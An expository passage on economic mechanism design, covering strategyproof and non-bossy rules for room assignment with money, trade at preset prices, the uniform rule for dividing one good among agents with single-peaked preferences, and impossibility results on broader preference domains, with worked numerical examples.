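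The money can depend only on who gets which room. Suppose two profiles lead to the same assignment of rooms. Starting from either profile, the students switch one at a time to the same new reports, in which each likes her room, compared with the others, even more than she did in either profile. As in the proof of Maskin monotonicity, strategyproofness and non-bossiness keep the whole allocation the same, including the money. Both starting points lead to the same final profile, so the money must have been the same in both. With three students and three rooms, there are only six assignments, so there are at most six distributions of the \$300.

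Paes Leme and colleagues prove this for a wide class of problems with payments. Their result generalizes one Schummer published in 2000 and explains why the Vickrey auction can't be non-bossy, since bidder 1 can win at any of infinitely many prices.

Neutrality leaves only one possible distribution of money. If all the students swap two rooms in their reports, those rooms also swap places in the assignment, but each student's money stays the same. Renaming the rooms can turn any assignment into any other, so every assignment must come with the same distribution. For example, student 1 might always get \$120 and the others \$90 each. With the money fixed, the students can influence only who gets which room, and only their rankings of the rooms matter. By Svensson's 1999 theorem, the mechanism must assign the rooms by serial dictatorship.

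The \$300 therefore can't compensate anyone for a bad room. Without neutrality, the designer could attach \$50 to room $a$, \$100 to $b$ and \$150 to $c$ and let the students pick in a fixed order. This mechanism is strategyproof and non-bossy, but the amounts can't adjust if everyone still prefers $a$. Svensson and Larsson show that if the students already own the rooms and the mechanism must not make any of them worse off, prices are again fixed and top trading cycles decide who gets which room.

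If a rule is allowed to be bossy, compensation can depend on the reports. *Strategy-Proof and Fair Wages* (Svensson, 2004) characterizes the strategyproof and fair rules for assigning jobs and money. These rules are bossy, like the Vickrey auction, and their payments generally don't add up to a fixed budget.

### Trade at preset prices

When agents trade several divisible goods, efficiency depends on the rates at which they would exchange one good for another, and agents may gain by misreporting those rates. Leonid Hurwicz showed in 1972 that in a two-person exchange economy, no strategyproof and efficient rule can guarantee that both people end up at least as well off as if they had kept what they own. Lin Zhou proved in 1991 that even without this guarantee, a strategyproof and efficient rule for two people must be dictatorial. In 2002, Serizawa extended Hurwicz's result to any number of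 agents.

With three or more agents, Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein's rule is strategyproof, efficient and not dictatorial, but it is bossy. *Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences* (Arribillaga and Bonifacio, 2025) cites a 2013 result by Takeshi Momi that only dictatorships are strategyproof, efficient and non-bossy.

In *Strategy-Proof Exchange*, Barberà and Jackson (1995) dropped the efficiency requirement and found that strategyproof trade must take place at a finite number of proportions fixed in advance. Suppose three agents each own ten apples and ten pears and can trade only at one pear per apple. Agent 1 wants to buy six apples, agent 2 wants to buy one and agent 3 wants to sell four. Agent 3 sells four apples, agent 2 buys one and agent 1 buys the other three. No one can improve the price by lying, and agent 1 can't get more apples by asking for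 more.

A preset price may be too high or too low for trades that would benefit everyone. Suppose agent 1 would pay up to three pears for an apple, while agents 2 and 3 would sell one for anything above two pears. At one pear per apple, all three want to buy, so no one trades. At a price of 2.5 pears, they could all gain.

A rule can use more than one price. *Simple Social Choice Rules for Exchange* (Tierney, 2021) describes Barberà and Jackson's rules for two goods as using at most $n-1$ preset prices for $n$ agents. The number of agents who want to buy determines which price applies. Barberà and Jackson show that the rules remain inefficient in the limit as the economy grows.

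Their characterization for two goods assumes non-bossiness, along with anonymity, voluntary participation and a technical condition on ties. Tierney requires non-bossiness only for agents who end up not trading, but also requires that the rule be continuous and that agents be able to communicate everything it needs in finitely many numbers. Prices are still preset under these conditions, so full non-bossiness isn't necessary for fixed prices. However, there are more ways to ration the buyers or sellers when one side wants to trade more than the other.

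Once a price is fixed, an agent can trade apples for pears at only one rate, so she has an ideal amount to trade and likes other amounts less the further they are from it in either direction. The rule only has to determine who trades less than her ideal amount, and that problem has a very good solution.

### Dividing a single good

Suppose a group must divide $\Omega$ units of one good, such as the hours of work on a shared project, with nothing left over. Preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each agent $i$ has an ideal amount $p_i$, her peak, and of any two amounts on the same side of it she prefers the closer one. The uniform rule gives her

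$$u_i = \begin{cases} \min\{p_i, \lambda\} & \text{if } \sum_j p_j \geq \Omega, \\ \max\{p_i, \lambda\} & \text{if } \sum_j p_j < \Omega, \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the shares add up to $\Omega$. If the agents want too much in total, $\lambda$ is a common upper limit. If they want too little, it is a common lower limit.

With 12 units and peaks of 2, 6 and 8, the agents want 16 units in total. Agent 1 gets her 2 units, and the other two share the remaining 10 equally, so $\lambda = 5$ and the shares are 2, 5 and 5. If the peaks were 1, 2 and 5, the agents would want only 8 units. Then $\lambda$ would be 3.5, and the shares would be 3.5, 3.5 and 5.

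The rule is efficient because the agents who don't receive their peak amounts either all want more or all want less. In the first example, agents 2 and 3 want more and agent 1 has exactly what she wants, so no one can gain without taking units that another agent wants to keep. The rule is also envy-free, since agents 2 and 3 have the largest shares and want even more, so neither would swap with agent 1. It is anonymous because its formula uses only the peaks. A deterministic rule can be anonymous here because agents with the same peak can receive the same amount.

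Agent 2 can't gain by lying when the others report 2 and 8. She gets 5 if she asks for 5 or more, 2 if she asks for less than 2, and otherwise the amount she asks for. Her menu is therefore every amount from 2 to 5, and the rule gives her the one closest to her peak of 6. With single-peaked preferences, the amount in an interval closest to the peak is always the best.

The rule is also consistent, and therefore non-bossy. If agent 2 leaves with her 5 units, the rule still divides the remaining 7 into 2 for agent 1 and 5 for agent 3.

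Groups cannot gain by lying either. Suppose agents 2 and 3 lie together. Agent 1 honestly asks for 2 and always gets at least that much, so the other two have at most 10 units to share, and one can gain only if the other loses. If agents 1 and 2 lie together, agent 1 must still get exactly 2 units to avoid a loss. Agent 2 could then gain only if agent 3 got less than 5. But agent 3 asks for 8, so she gets less than 5 only if the common limit is below 5, and then agent 2 gets less than 5 too. Yves Sprumont proved in 1991 that the uniform rule is group strategyproof in general and that it is the only efficient, strategyproof and anonymous rule. Stephen Ching proved in 1994 that equal treatment of equals can replace anonymity.

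The uniform rule's success with one good doesn't carry over to two. Suppose two agents divide 10 units each of water and fertilizer, and each wants 8 units of both. Applying the rule to each good separately gives each agent 5 units of both. Agent 1 cares more about water and agent 2 more about fertilizer, so both would prefer to trade a unit of one for a unit of the other. They can get the same result by lying together, with agent 1 asking for only 4 units of fertilizer and agent 2 for only 4 units of water. The rule is still strategyproof and non-bossy, but it is neither efficient nor group strategyproof.

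### Preferences with more than one hill

A single good isn't enough either. In a December 2025 paper, Arribillaga and Bonifacio keep the assumption that each agent has a unique ideal amount but let her rank the other amounts in any way. Their example is farmers who lose a subsidy if their water use falls within a certain band. A farmer may then prefer an amount just below or just above the band to any amount inside it.

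Suppose agent 2 in the first example still wants 6 units most but loses her subsidy if she receives between 4.5 and 5.5. The uniform rule gives her 5, so she loses the subsidy. If she asks for 4, she gets 4 and keeps it, which she prefers. The amount on her menu closest to her peak is no longer the best one for her, so the rule isn't strategyproof.

Arribillaga and Bonifacio prove that on this larger domain, no rule is efficient and strategyproof while guaranteeing everyone a share at least as good as an equal one. With two agents, agent 1's share determines agent 2's, so dividing the good amounts to choosing a single number. As in voting over three or more alternatives, a strategyproof and efficient choice then requires a dictator. The proof extends to larger groups by induction on the number of agents.

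They also show an impossibility result for non-bossiness that doesn't assume any incentive condition. A rule is own-peak-only if an agent can't change her share without changing her reported peak. When preferences are single-peaked, every efficient and strategyproof rule has this property. On the larger domain, no rule for three or more agents can be own-peak-only, efficient and non-bossy.

To see why, suppose three agents share 12 units and each wants 7 most, and a rule gives each of them 4. Now suppose agent 1 reports that she prefers 3 to 4, and agent 2 reports that she prefers 5 to 4, while both still want 7 most. Their own shares can't change because their peaks haven't, and by non-bossiness the other shares stay the same too. But moving one unit from agent 1 to agent 2 would now benefit both. The same argument works for any other division of the 12 units. At most one agent can get exactly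 7, so there are always two who miss their peaks, have something to divide between them and could both prefer a different split.

Single-peaked preferences exclude this case. An agent who wants 7 units most must prefer 4 to 3, so her peak is enough to show that she wouldn't give up one of her 4 units. The impossibility results need only a small part of the larger domain. They hold if, for any two amounts, an agent could rank one best and the other worst. Single-peaked preferences don't allow this, because the worst amount is always nothing or everything.

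A designer who accepts some inefficiency can still use a rule that depends only on peaks. Arribillaga and Bonifacio describe a family of such rules that are not obviously manipulable, meaning that no lie improves an agent's worst or best case. The rule selects a group whose peaks total equals the sum of its members' equal shares, gives those members their peaks and gives everyone else an equal share. If three agents with peaks of 2, 6 and 8 divide 12 units, an equal share is 4. The peaks of agents 1 and 2 add up to 8, or two equal shares, so they get 2 and 6, and agent 3 gets 4.

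Some rules in this family are bossy, but a rule is non-bossy if it considers only a fixed sequence of groups, each contained in the one before, and picks the largest that qualifies. Such a rule might first check all three agents and then only agents 1 and 2. If the peaks are 2, 5 and 8, neither group qualifies and everyone gets 4 units. Agent 1 could get 3 by reporting a peak of 3, although the same report might also leave her with 4. If her preferences are single-peaked, she would like to give up two of her four units, and agents 2 and 3 would each like one more.
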